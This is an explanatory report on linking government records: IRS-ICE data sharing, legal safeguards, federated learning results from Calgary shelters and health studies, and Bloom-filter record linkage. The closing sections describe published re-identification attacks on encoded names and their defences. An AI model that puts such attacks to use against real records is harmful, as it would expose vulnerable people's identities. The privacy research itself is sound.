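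The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer it asked about. The IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode, and had disclosed 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the policy. An appeals court in Washington upheld the block on 8 September 2026 (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The Treasury's tax inspector general had also found that the agencies' agreement did not meet data protection requirements (Law360, *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says*). In October, judges at a second appeals court suggested that the government's reading of the tax code could expose nearly anyone's returns (Law360, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

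In late 2026, the government could use SAVE to check voters but could not send addresses to ICE under the blocked policy. So far the results have depended on which statute covers the record.

The IRS disclosed addresses from its own records, and SAVE's new checks run against Social Security's own databases, so neither project needed agencies to merge their files. Keeping records separate therefore doesn't prevent their reuse, and federated learning wouldn't prevent it either. But separation does force an enforcement agency to ask each agency that holds records, and that agency's lawyers may refuse the request.

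### What the usual protections cover

Many research projects separate identifiers from content. One team receives names and birth dates but no facts about services, and gives each person an index number. The analysts receive the facts and the index numbers but no names, so neither team can look up a named person's history. SyRI's foundation, by contrast, had both kinds of data and coded the names afterwards. But separation does little to prevent singling out, because in the city of one million, 90% of people are alone in their groups whether or not the file contains names.

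A trusted third party often handles the names, so the agencies don't have to show their client lists to each other. But that one organisation sees all the lists, so its independence is very important. Independence was a weakness of SyRI, because the committee that advised the minister on each project consisted of bodies with their own interest in catching fraud.

Secure research environments check outgoing results, which makes theft harder and helps keep small, identifiable groups out of published tables, but an analyst who recognises someone can still read that person's record. These environments also suit research better than casework. US law defines a statistical purpose as describing or analysing groups without identifying their members (National Academies, *Innovations in Federal Statistics*, 2017), so a list of people to contact before they become homeless doesn't qualify.

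Agreements can restrict reuse directly. The US Census Bureau negotiated with every state for the records behind a programme that links data on employers and workers. Those agreements do not allow the bureau to use the records for anything else, even to improve its ten-year census. This limit is strong as long as the bureau respects it and no later law overrides it.

In the United States, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act, covers many of the record matches that federal agencies run to decide who qualifies for benefits or to recover payments. The agencies must sign an agreement that states the purpose and legal authority of the match, and a data integrity board must approve it. Before an agency cuts someone's benefits because of a match, it must normally verify the information and give the person notice and a chance to contest it. The Data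 Quality Campaign says that the usual federal process also includes a public notice and a role for the agency's inspector general.

These rules address mistakes and secrecy, problems that coding the names can't fix. Someone like the Louisiana voter would have a chance to correct the record before losing a benefit. But the 1988 act exempts many research and statistical matches, and it doesn't cover a match between a charity and a city if they use no federal records. If the Supreme Court's provisional reading of the 1996 immigration law holds, other statutes can also override parts of the Privacy Act.

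### The case for governed linkage

Governments that run linked systems generally say that safeguards make them acceptable. The Dutch state argued that SyRI's objective criteria and procedural rules kept the intrusion to a minimum. Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden offer a better example. They base their official statistics on linked registers of people, companies and addresses, and have a firm legal basis for doing so. Their experience shows that linkage can be a routine part of government, but not how much privacy people lose.

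The National Academies also say that administrative records benefit the public, because they reduce what agencies need to ask people in surveys and cover small groups that surveys miss. A national health survey might include only a handful of people with a rare combination of illnesses, while an insurer's records could include many more. Those people have much to gain from research on linked data, but the rarity of their combination makes them easier to single out.

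The Data Quality Campaign sees the danger in sharing data behind closed doors. It wants senior agency officials and members of the public to govern linkage together, and it wants the people who supply the data to benefit, for instance through simpler applications for food assistance or college. It also acknowledges that some states may hesitate to centralise benefit applications because the federal government might ask for the data for purposes that Congress never authorised. Even a state that governs its own linked system well cannot rule out such requests.

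## Training one model while the records stay at each agency

In federated learning, the agencies send the coordinator only model parameters, so there is no linked dataset for anyone to steal or reuse. The standard way to combine the parameters is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced.

### Federated averaging

Before training, the agencies agree on the columns. Every shelter must describe its clients by the same facts in the same units, because a parameter that multiplies "nights in month 1" is meaningless at a shelter that counts check-ins. *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets each hospital map its own columns to a shared dictionary and rejects values that break the dictionary's rules. Agencies also need a common scale for their numbers, which they can work out from summaries of their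 data. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (Ding, Knoll and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals in Utrecht and Heidelberg each summarised their own scans and a server combined the two summaries into one plan for the model.

The coordinator then gives the model random starting parameters and sends every agency the same copy. An agency runs the model on its own records and measures the error, called the loss. It calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After a set number of steps it returns its parameters, and the coordinator averages them:

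w(t+1) = Σ (n_k/n) w_k(t)

Here w_k(t) is the value that agency k returns in round t, n_k is its number of records, and n is the total for all agencies. Suppose three agencies with 1,000, 300 and 100 records return 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 for one parameter. The new shared value is

(1,000 × 0.80 + 300 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.20) / 1,400 = 970 / 1,400 ≈ 0.693

A plain average would be 0.50. Weighting by records gives every record the same influence, so the largest agency accounts for 71% of the result. The coordinator repeats this calculation for every parameter, then starts the next round.

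Averaging models works better when they start from the same values. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 examples. When the two networks started from different random values, their average performed badly. Two networks can do the same job with their parts arranged differently, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. When both started from the same values, the average had a lower loss on the full set of training digits than either network alone. Federated averaging gets this benefit in every round because all the agencies start from the shared model they have just received.

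### One local step or many

If each agency takes a single step per round, using all its records, federated averaging is exactly equivalent to training on the pooled rows. Write g_k for agency k's gradient and η for the step size. Each agency returns w − ηg_k, and the weights n_k/n add up to one, so the average is

Σ (n_k/n)(w − ηg_k) = w − η Σ (n_k/n) g_k

The sum on the right is the gradient over all the rows together, because the pooled loss is itself the average of the agencies' losses, weighted by records. (The pooled rows are the agencies' files stacked on top of each other, without any linking.)

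Averaging after every training step takes many rounds. Agencies therefore take many local steps before each average, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in McMahan and colleagues' experiments. But this is no longer equivalent to training on the pooled records, and if the agencies' data differ, the resulting model can be wrong.

Two invented shelters have the same number of clients, and a model with one parameter, w, predicts each client's weeks of shelter use next month as w times their weeks this month. Everyone at shelter A stayed two weeks this month and two weeks the next, so the best w for A is 1. Everyone at shelter B stayed one week and then left, so the best w for B is 0. On the pooled rows, w = 0.80 minimises the squared error. This is closer to A's value because A's clients stayed twice as long this month, so a change in w shifts their predictions twice as much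 as those for B's clients.

With a starting value of 0.50 and a step size of 0.1, one local step moves the parameter to 0.70 at shelter A and 0.45 at shelter B. The average is 0.575, the same value that one step on the pooled rows would give. With more local steps, each shelter moves further towards its own best value before the coordinator averages, and the shared parameter settles at a different value from the one that training on the pooled rows would reach.

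| Local steps per round | Value at which the shared parameter settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.53 |
| Until each shelter reaches its own best value | 0.50 |

Extra rounds do not help, because at these values the two shelters' moves cancel out in the average. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this problem client drift in *SCAFFOLD* and prove that it slows federated averaging even when everyone takes part in every round and uses all their data. Smaller steps reduce the drift but require more rounds.

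Their remedy is to correct every local step. Each agency subtracts an estimate of its own gradient and adds an estimate of the average gradient across agencies. At the correct value of 0.80, shelter A's gradient is −0.8 and B's is +0.8, so without a correction A would move up and B down. The average gradient is zero, so with the correction both stay where they are. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) also describes the ideal correction as one that leaves every participant with a gradient of zero at the joint optimum. The agencies must store their corrections between rounds and exchange a second set of numbers along with the parameters.

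### The Calgary simulation

In the Calgary study, Taib and colleagues trained a small neural network with plain federated averaging on the eight shelters' sleep records from 2009 to 2019. The network uses the first 90 days of a person's shelter record to predict which of three patterns the first 548 days will follow. Transitional users stay briefly and leave, chronic users stay for long periods, and episodic users come and go. The network's inputs were the number of nights the person slept in a shelter in each of ten nine-day blocks, the total number of nights, and the number of episodes, meaning runs of stays with gaps of less than 30 days.

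The records don't include the pattern each person followed, so the researchers first had to create labels. They plotted each person as a point, with total nights on one axis and episodes on the other, and used k-means to find three groups. K-means starts with three centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. For the federated version, each shelter ran k-means on its own clients and sent its three centres to the coordinator. The coordinator averaged them, weighting each shelter by its number of clients, and the shelters relabelled their clients using the averaged centres.

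These averages can differ from the true centres. Suppose one shelter has 3,000 clients, including 100 chronic users averaging 300 nights, and another has 1,000 clients, including 400 chronic users averaging 100 nights. Weighting each average by the shelter's total clients gives a centre of 250 nights, but the 500 chronic users actually average 140. The paper doesn't report how many people received different labels under the two methods.

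To simulate separate agencies, the researchers gave each person a different identity number at each shelter, so someone known to three shelters appeared in the data as three people. The federated model trained for 75 rounds, and in each round every shelter made 15 passes through its own records. That makes 1,125 passes, compared with 200 for the centralised and isolated models, so the models weren't trained equally. The researchers held back a fifth of the data for testing and averaged the results of ten random starts.

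| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Federated | 0.538 | 0.650 |
| Isolated | 0.506 | 0.466 |

Federated training closed about half of the gap in precision between isolated and centralised training, and 85% of the gap in recall. The remaining loss in accuracy was about the same as when the centralised model made its prediction a month earlier, with only the first 60 days of each record (precision 0.530, recall 0.634).

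The overall figures are close to unweighted averages of the three patterns, so they give the small chronic group about as much weight as the large transitional one. The results for each pattern look less clear-cut than the overall figures.

| Pattern | Measure | Centralised | Federated | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional | Precision | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Transitional | Recall | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
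| Episodic | Precision | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Episodic | Recall | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Chronic | Precision | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Chronic | Recall | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

Most of the federated model's advantage over isolated training is in finding chronic users, the people whom shelters most want to reach early. It found 69% of them, almost as many as the centralised model, while the isolated models found only 20%. Precision for episodic and chronic users hardly changed, and recall for transitional users fell, so Taib and colleagues are too generous in concluding that people in all three groups benefit.

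The fall matters because most newcomers are transitional. If 850 of every 1,000 newcomers are transitional, the centralised model would wrongly mark about 150 of those 850 as long-term users, and the federated model about 270. The researchers want a flag to prompt a conversation with a support worker, not to decide who gets housing, so a false alarm takes up staff time but does little other harm. Still, the federated model would add about 120 conversations per 1,000 newcomers, which is a lot for a busy shelter.

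The results by shelter, from smallest to largest, show who gained.

| Clients | Precision, federated | Precision, isolated | Recall, federated | Recall, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 293 | 0.381 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.636 |
| 1,207 | 0.515 | 0.249 | 0.536 | 0.386 |
| 2,386 | 0.411 | 0.203 | 0.641 | 0.397 |
| 7,063 | 0.443 | 0.343 | 0.659 | 0.388 |
| 11,713 | 0.473 | 0.341 | 0.607 | 0.353 |
| 12,017 | 0.502 | 0.570 | 0.670 | 0.411 |
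| 15,065 | 0.605 | 0.499 | 0.549 | 0.452 |
| 28,523 | 0.581 | 0.629 | 0.716 | 0.568 |

Precision doubled and recall rose at the shelters with 1,207 and 2,386 clients. The largest shelter gained 15 points of recall but lost 5 of precision, so it has less reason to join than the others, which depend heavily on its data. Recall fell at the smallest shelter, but the researchers set that result aside because the test sample there had only about 70 clients, perhaps ten of them long-term users. That is reasonable, but it leaves the benefit unproven for the smallest agencies.

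### Limits of the Calgary result

The simulation ran all eight agencies on one MacBook, so it tested the mathematics of federated training but not the practical work of getting eight organisations to do it. The Calgary Homeless Foundation, which provides the record system that most of the city's homelessness agencies use, had already screened the data for invalid entries. The shelters' records also had the same columns from the start. In a city where the columns differ, someone would have to standardise them before training could begin.

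The test labels came from the linked dataset. This was the fairest way to compare the three models, since linked records show what people really did. But a city that chooses federated learning because it can't link its records would not have those labels, so it couldn't calculate the scores in these tables. Testing on the linked labels also complicates the comparison with isolated training. Each isolated model was trained on its own shelter's labels, so some of its errors may reflect a different definition of "chronic" rather than a shortage of data. Training the isolated models on the linked labels would have separated the two causes.

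The researchers also divided people into training and test groups at random, so they trained and tested the model on data from the same years. A shelter would use the model on next year's newcomers, whose habits may differ from those of earlier newcomers. The published tables give averages over the ten runs but not how much the runs varied, which makes small differences hard to judge. Taib and colleagues did not measure the cost of either method, though they argue that federated learning saves money.

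### The German statistical office's simulations

*The Applicability of Federated Learning to Official Statistics* (Stock, Hauke and colleagues, 2023) compares federated with centralised training in three simulations. Germany's Federal Statistical Office and the University of Hamburg ran them to see whether federated learning could give official statisticians access to data whose owners won't hand it over.

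The first model predicted health insurance charges from age, sex, body mass index, number of children and smoking. The researchers had only 1,338 records, which they suspect were made up, and split them by region. They scored the model by R², the share of the variation in charges that its predictions account for. The centralised neural network reached 81.5% and the federated one 78.4%.

The second, more substantial simulation treated 12 weather stations in Beijing as separate participants, with more than 420,000 hourly records between them. The model used 48 hours of weather measurements to classify the current level of fine dust as low, medium or high. Accuracy was 72.4% with centralised training and 68.0% with federated training. Guessing would score about 33%, because the researchers set the limits so that the three classes were equally common. The 4.4-point gap is smaller than the standard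 deviation between test runs, which was 4.9 points for the centralised model and 7.6 for the federated one. An earlier study of Beijing's air by other researchers, using somewhat different data, found a drop of 4 points.

The third model estimated how far mobile phone users travel in a day from the quality of their connections, with the data divided among three network operators. Both versions did poorly, with an R² of 0.130 for the centralised version and 0.114 for the federated one.

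These comparisons use the same kind of model for federated and centralised training, so they understate how much accuracy federated learning loses. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, had a higher R² than the centralised neural network on both the insurance data (84.5%) and the phone data (0.158). Decision trees have no common list of parameters to average, so federated averaging can't train a random forest, although specialised federated methods for trees exist. Someone with all the data in one place could use the forest, and the federated network's R² was 7% lower than the forest's on the insurance data and 28% lower on the phone data. The Calgary comparison used the same neural network throughout, so it doesn't show whether a different centralised model would have done better.

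The phone data belonged to a company called umlaut and never left its premises, so the statisticians had to build a model for data they couldn't see. They needed basic facts about the columns and their distributions before they could choose a type of model. Tuning the training settings took many trial runs, and umlaut had limited time for them, which may be one reason the model did so poorly. When the software failed on the company's machines, the statisticians had trouble reproducing the error. In this project one partner held all the data, and Stock and colleagues expect the work to be harder with several. They recommend practical pilot studies as a next step.

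In the simulations, even small datasets needed at least 50 rounds of training. None of the simulations trained a model on a single participant's data, so they can't show whether a participant would have done just as well alone.

### Results from health care

Public bodies are still interested in the method. *GuidaPA* (2026), for example, proposes a chatbot that several public administrations would train together. But the newer accuracy measurements come from health care, and two studies from 2026 include all three training arrangements.

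*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) predicted iron deficiency from routine blood counts at 25 English blood donation centres. The study simulated the federation and adapted the shared model to each centre. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used 122,251 hospital stays that included intensive care, from three American health systems, to predict 12 events after the first day, such as death or the need for a ventilator.

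Both studies report AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The table also includes Calgary's results, for which only recall is available, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Study and measure | Records per institution | Isolated | Federated | Centralised |
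|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, recall | 293 to 28,523 clients | 0.466 | 0.650 | 0.683 |
| Zhang and colleagues, AUC | about 2,200 samples on average | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Burkhart and colleagues, AUC | 22,000 to 65,756 stays | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.800 |

At the blood donation centres, federated training performed as well as centralised training, and 24 of the 25 centres did better than when they trained alone. The centres whose own models were weakest gained most, as in Calgary. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because a centre that scores badly through bad luck has more room to improve.

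Federated training gave the large hospitals no improvement over training on all their own data. Even centralised training raised their AUC by only 0.013, so federated learning had little room to help. Burkhart and colleagues then repeated the test with less local data and found that the shared models helped most when a hospital had few records. Local models became competitive at roughly 3,000 training examples, though the number varied by hospital and measure. This threshold doesn't apply directly to shelters, since a Calgary shelter with 11,713 clients still gained 25 points of recall, perhaps because chronic users are rare or because of the labelling problem. Still, both studies show that federated learning is mainly useful to institutions with little data of their own.

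The hospital study's results on the number of rounds were more encouraging. The average AUC rose from 0.767 with one round to 0.779 with five and 0.781 with ten, and 50 rounds brought no further gain. Stock and colleagues recommend that the coordinator use an adaptive method, which adjusts the size of its changes as training proceeds, and they used one called FedAdam for the insurance data. In the hospital study, however, FedAdam did worse than plain averaging. Its AUC was 0.132 to 0.168 below that of centralised training, compared with 0.011 to 0.024 below for plain averaging. Agencies should therefore expect to try several methods, which is slow when nobody can see all the data.

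Wider comparisons usually find a small gap between federated and centralised training, though some gaps are large. *Federated Forensics* cites a 2020 result in which ten health institutions reached 99% of the performance of a centralised model. *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark of federated methods on five medical datasets, found that the best federated result came within one point of the centralised score, or beat it, on three of them. On the other two it was 3.2 and 7.6 points behind. The 7.6-point gap was for chest X-rays, where centralised training scored 92.4 and the federated results ranged from 71.2 to 84.8. A poor choice of federated method or setting can therefore lower the score more than the decision to federate does.

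A federated model can also perform well on average but worse on unusual cases. *Federated training performs as well as centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion* (2026) describes a model, trained across five sites, that generates artificial brain scans. It matched centralised training on most measures, but its scans included fewer of the atypical brains found in real patients. Chronic shelter users are also a small and unusual group, so agencies should check the results for them separately, as the Calgary researchers did.

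The way the data are divided can substantially change the result. Sadilek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy-first health research with federated learning*, repeated eight published health studies with federated methods and mostly reproduced the original findings. One study had examined whether tuberculosis patients with HIV were more likely to have the disease outside the lungs. In the centralised analysis, HIV was associated with odds about 3.2 times as high. The figure was 3.9 when the researchers treated each patient as a separate participant, but only 1.2, almost no association, when they grouped patients by medical centre. They attribute this to the data not being sufficient to determine the answer reliably. An agency that saw only the grouped result would have had no reason to suspect that it differed from the centralised one.

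Few of these tests involved institutions training a model together over a real network. Süwer and colleagues cite a review of 612 health care studies in which only 5.2% were real-life applications, and their own trial at ten hospitals has not started. Zhang and colleagues have installed their software at five institutions in four countries but are still waiting for approvals to begin live training there.

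Hospitals in Utrecht and Heidelberg trained a model together that outlines organs on the scans of children with abdominal tumours, so that doctors can protect those organs during radiotherapy. The hospitals' firewalls blocked direct connections, so Heidelberg exchanged parameters with the server in Utrecht through a cloud folder. The federated model did about as well as each hospital's own model on that hospital's patients, and better than either on the other hospital's patients. Among 16 patients with one kidney, it mistakenly marked the kidney that surgeons had removed twice, compared with three times for the Utrecht model and ten for the Heidelberg model.

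Ding and colleagues never pooled the scans, so they could not say how close the model came to one trained centrally. Most agencies that need federated learning will be unable to make that comparison either. But each agency can hold back some of its own records and use them to compare the shared model with one it trained alone, which is enough to decide whether to keep taking part.

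## When the same person is known to several agencies

Federated averaging has no step that brings one person's records together, so it treats each agency's entry as a separate person. If someone also uses other shelters, an agency's records cover only part of that person's shelter use, and so does any label the agency derives from them. The shared model can fit those records and labels and still be wrong about the person. An agency that tests the model only on its own held-back records can miss this error entirely.

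### One person, three files

Suppose someone spends 40 nights at shelter A, 35 at shelter B and 30 at shelter C. The shelters label each client as a short-term or long-term user, depending on which group centre is nearer, and the centres are at 20 and 160 nights. (Calgary's method had three groups and also counted episodes.)

| Record | Nights | Distance from 20 | Distance from 160 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
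| Shelter A | 40 | 20 | 120 | short-term |
| Shelter B | 35 | 15 | 125 | short-term |
| Shelter C | 30 | 10 | 130 | short-term |
| All three linked | 105 | 85 | 55 | long-term |

One long-term user is now counted as three short-term ones, so the model trains on three wrong examples and this person has three times the influence of someone who used a single shelter. In practice, the shelters would also calculate the centres from split records. That would probably lower the long-term centre and correct some of these labels, but it would also label some people with moderate stays at one shelter as long-term users.

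Splitting a record can also change the number of episodes. Someone who sleeps at shelter A in January, at B in February and March, and at A again in April has used shelters without a break. A's file has a 59-day gap, long enough to start a new episode, so A counts two episodes and may label a continuous user as intermittent.

Extra training rounds or a correction for client drift won't fix this. At best, they bring federated averaging closer to the result of training on the agencies' files stacked together, where the person still appears three times. The gap between centralised and federated training in the Calgary simulation therefore has at least two causes, the averaging and the missing links. Taib and colleagues could have separated them by also training a model on the stacked, unlinked files, but they compared only the three usual arrangements.

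### The same gap in daily use

Even with perfect labels, each shelter can train the model only on its own records. Suppose a newcomer to the city spends 30 nights at shelter A, the next 30 at B and the next 30 at C. A linked record would include all 90 nights, but each shelter can enter only 30. B and C also start counting on the person's first night with them, so they treat someone who has already been homeless for a month or two as new.

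A's record for this person looks just like the record of someone who stayed 30 nights and then found a flat. No model can distinguish two people whose inputs are identical. If 100 of A's clients have this pattern, and 20 moved to other shelters and became long-term users while 80 found housing, the best the model can do is give each of them a risk of 20%.

The Calgary results probably already include this loss, because Taib and colleagues scored the federated model against linked labels, apparently using each shelter's own records as inputs. Recall was still only about three points below the centralised model's, which suggests that one shelter's records are often enough. The comparison is rough, though, because someone known to three shelters counts once in the centralised test and probably three times in the federated one.

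### How much the Calgary shelters overlap

The eight client lists in that study have 78,267 entries for 50,455 people, which works out to an average of 1.55 shelters per person. Taib and colleagues do not report this average.

The average doesn't determine how many people used more than one shelter. There are 27,812 more entries than people. If nobody used more than two shelters, 27,812 people used two, or 55% of the total. If those who used more than one shelter each used as many as the list sizes allow, about 6,000 people (12%) could account for all the extra entries.

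The lists also cover eleven years, whereas the model's inputs cover 90 days and its labels cover 548 days. Someone who used one shelter in 2010 and another in 2018 adds to the overlap, but no 90-day record was split between the two shelters. The overlap that matters for prediction is therefore smaller than 1.55. However, the count of 50,455 people depends on the Calgary Homeless Foundation's linkage, and any matches it missed would make the true overlap larger.

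### Comparing names without showing them

Private record linkage finds people who appear in several agencies' records by comparing scrambled names and birth dates. Ordinary scrambling works only if every agency spells a name the same way, because changing one letter completely changes a good cryptographic code. The codes for SMITH and SMYTH, for example, would have no visible connection.

Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher (2009), in *Privacy-preserving record linkage using Bloom filters*, proposed a code that keeps similar names similar. A Bloom filter is a row of bits, all 0 at the start, that records which items a set contains. To encode SMITH, an agency adds a blank at each end and cuts the name into overlapping pairs of characters:

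_S, SM, MI, IT, TH, H_

The agency then puts each pair through several hash functions, which are formulas that turn text into a position in the row and are hard to reverse. It sets the bit at each of those positions to 1, or leaves it alone if it is already 1. In the paper's example, which uses a row of 30 bits and two hash functions, the pair _S sets bits 1 and 5.

SMYTH gives the pairs _S, SM, MY, YT, TH and H_. Four of the six are the same as for SMITH, and they set the same bits. The Dice coefficient measures how far two filters agree:

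D = 2h / (a + b)

Here a and b are the numbers of 1s in the two filters, and h is the number of positions where both have a 1. SMITH's filter has 11 ones, SMYTH's has 10, and they share 8, so

D = (2 × 8) / (11 + 10) = 16/21 ≈ 0.76

Identical names score 1, and names with nothing in common score close to 0. Applying the same formula directly to the letter pairs gives (2 × 4) / (6 + 6) ≈ 0.67. The filters score slightly higher because different pairs sometimes set the same bit, which leaves fewer ones in each row.

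The agencies agree on a secret key for the hash functions and send their filters to a third party that doesn't have the key. If they sent the filters to each other, either agency could use the key to encode a list of names and look for them in the other's file. Schnell and colleagues tested the method on two German administrative databases of about 15,000 people each, and it matched people about as well as comparing the unscrambled names did.

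### The 2025 Calgary linkage

In *Understanding Housing and Homelessness System Access by Linking Administrative Data*, Geoffrey Messier, Sam Elliott and Dallas Seitz used Bloom filters to link records from across Calgary's homelessness system. The records came from 20 emergency shelters and more than 2,000 housing programmes between October 1995 and December 2023. The system created a new profile each time someone used a new programme, and by the end it held 235,230 profiles. The agencies encoded the first name, last name, and day, month and year of birth in five separate filters before releasing them to the researchers.

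The Foundation's staff prepared a test set by hand. They picked 326 profiles at random, compared each with the ten profiles closest to it in spelling, and found 775 matches. In 54% of these, all five fields were identical. The staff thought that differences of up to three characters were mostly typing errors or short forms, such as "Geoff" for "Geoffrey", while bigger differences seemed deliberate. Some people apparently choose to give different services different names, and linkage may miss them. The staff checked only the ten closest profiles, so the test set leaves out people whose names differ a great deal between profiles, and the study's recall figures are probably too high.

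Comparing every profile with every other takes

235,230 × 235,229 / 2 ≈ 27.7 billion

comparisons, which the researchers ran on one desktop computer with 32 processor cores. With so many comparisons, even one false match in a million would create nearly 28,000 false links.

The researchers tried several ways of deciding which pairs matched, including a small neural network. To get enough training examples, they made 16,058 artificial profiles with the same kinds of errors the staff had found. The method that worked best was a simple cut-off, which adds up the ones in all five filters, calculates a single Dice coefficient, and counts the pair as a match if the result is at least 0.75. Suppose two profiles have the surnames SMITH and SMYTH and agree on everything else, and each profile's other four filters have 30 ones in total. The combined score is then 2 × (8 + 30) / (41 + 40) ≈ 0.94, well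 above the cut-off.

The matched profiles then have to be grouped, with one group per person. If profile A matches B and B matches C, joining all three is risky, because a chain of near-matches can link different people. The most accurate grouping method makes one profile the centre of each group and includes only profiles that match it. On average, about 95% of the profiles in a group belonged to the right person, and the group contained about 94% of that person's known profiles. The published group sizes add up to about 96,900 people with an average of 2.4 profiles each, and only a third had a single profile.

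Messier, Elliott and Seitz then used the groups to recalculate how people had used 12 shelters from 2016 to 2021.

| Measure | Before linking | After linking |
|---|---|---|
| Average stays, all clients | 97.8 | 117.2 |
| Median stays, all clients | 11 | 14 |
| Average stays, heaviest 5% of users | 949.7 | 1,093.8 |
| Median stays, heaviest 5% of users | 846.5 | 979 |
| Median days from first to last stay, all clients | 42 | 54.5 |
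| Average number of shelters, all clients | 1.2 | 1.3 |

After linking, median stays among the heaviest 5% of users rose by nearly 16%, though part of the rise may come from a change in who belongs to that group. Linking doesn't add any nights, so the rise in the average for all clients implies that the number of clients fell by about 17%. The top 5% of a shorter list is a smaller group of heavier users, so its median would rise a little even if linking had added nothing to any heavy user's total.

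Bad linkage can distort data more than no linkage. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to 0.70 and merged groups that shared a profile, average stays among the heaviest users rose to 1,922.5, although the six years had only 2,192 nights. About 31% of the profiles in a group then belonged to someone else, so many of these extreme users were probably several people joined together. A model trained on such data would learn from false long-term users, whereas unlinked data hide real ones.

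### How far the two Calgary papers conflict

Messier, Elliott and Seitz conclude that linkage is "necessary" for understanding how a person uses the whole system. A year earlier, Taib and colleagues, including Messier, had argued that federated learning removes the need for direct linkage.

The two claims are mostly about different tasks. The earlier paper is about training a model to flag newcomers who may need help, which a model can do usefully with incomplete records. The later one is about describing how people move through the system. Federated averaging produces model parameters, from which a city can't work out how many shelters its residents use or how long they remain homeless.

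But the tasks overlap, because a training label also describes how someone used the system. The label depends on total nights and episodes, and the linkage study found that these totals change when records are joined. Without any linked data, a city also couldn't check how often its model is wrong about people who move between shelters. Federated learning therefore doesn't make linkage entirely unnecessary, even for prediction. But a city might need to link records only once, or only for a sample of past clients, rather than maintain a permanent linked dataset.

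The papers also describe the cost of linkage differently. Taib and colleagues call it complex and expensive, while Messier, Elliott and Seitz call private linkage considerably cheaper and more practical than moving all the agencies to a common data system. They compare linkage with different alternatives, and neither measures the cost. The computing was manageable, since a desktop computer could handle it. But the Foundation already collected data from every programme with provincial funding, so Calgary had an organisation that many cities would have to create.

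Private linkage as Calgary did it can correct the labels, but the linked data are anonymous, so a shelter still can't look up a client's stays elsewhere. The researchers consider this anonymity an advantage because agencies avoid the strict consent process that sharing names would require. But a model trained on complete histories might do badly at a shelter that has only partial ones. It may be better to take the labels from linked data and the inputs from each shelter's own file, so that the training inputs resemble those used in practice.

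Even sending back a label reveals something. If a shelter has 40 nights on file for a client and receives the label "long-term", its staff can guess that the client has stayed elsewhere. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (Christen, Schnell and Vidanage, 2025) describes a similar problem in standard linkage, where the matching unit tells each agency which of its records matched. A shelter that links its file with an HIV clinic's would learn which of its clients attend the clinic. The matching unit can instead send the list of matches to whoever joins the facts, so that the agencies don't learn which records matched. But then each agency has to hand over the facts on all its clients, even those with no match, which may break the law where linkage requires consent.

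### Attacks on the encodings

Bloom filters are useful for linkage because similar names produce similar filters, but this is also their main weakness. Common names produce common patterns, so someone with a typical list of names can match patterns to names by comparing how often each occurs. Schnell and colleagues warned of such frequency attacks when they proposed the method. Agencies can make these attacks harder by putting several identifiers in one filter, but *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records* (Kroll and Steinmetzer, 2014) showed that an automated attack could recover names from those filters as well.

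Newer attacks use the similarities between records. The attacker measures how closely the encoded records resemble each other, does the same for a list of known people, and looks for the best match between the two sets of similarities. Armknecht and Schäfer (2026), in *Breaking BAD?*, report that this works against all the standard encodings except a Bloom filter with an extra mixing step called diffusion. They then broke that encoding too, identifying up to 91.6% of the records in a test.

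The test favoured the attacker because its 1,000 invented records were made from only 40 first names, 25 surnames and two cities, and the attack depends on many records sharing parts of their names. The proportion identified in a real shelter file could be much lower. An attacker also needs a readable list that includes many of the same people, but that isn't hard to meet in a city where agencies have clients in common. Each shelter has a list of its own clients, and an employee who obtained the other agencies' filters could search them for those clients. Christen and colleagues point out that even trained staff at a trusted organisation may be careless or curious, or come under pressure to hand over data.

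The Calgary researchers measured how well their encodings matched people but did not measure how well they resisted attack. They used a separate filter for each field, which is a weak point. *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) warns against doing this with the same settings for every record, because a common first name then produces the same filter every time. A birth month is even easier to guess, because it has only twelve possible filters.

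Most defences make matching worse. A single filter for the whole record hides individual fields, but it also hides whether two records differ slightly in several fields or completely in one. *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* adds that single filters cope poorly with missing values, which are likely to be common in shelter records. Salting, another defence, uses a different key for each subgroup of people. DFG's *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, a summary of a German research project, reports that salting greatly reduces an attacker's chance of success. But if the key depends on birth year, a person's records will no longer match when one agency has recorded the wrong year. The same project found that the method used by German cancer registries was more vulnerable to almost trivial attacks than earlier publications had suggested.

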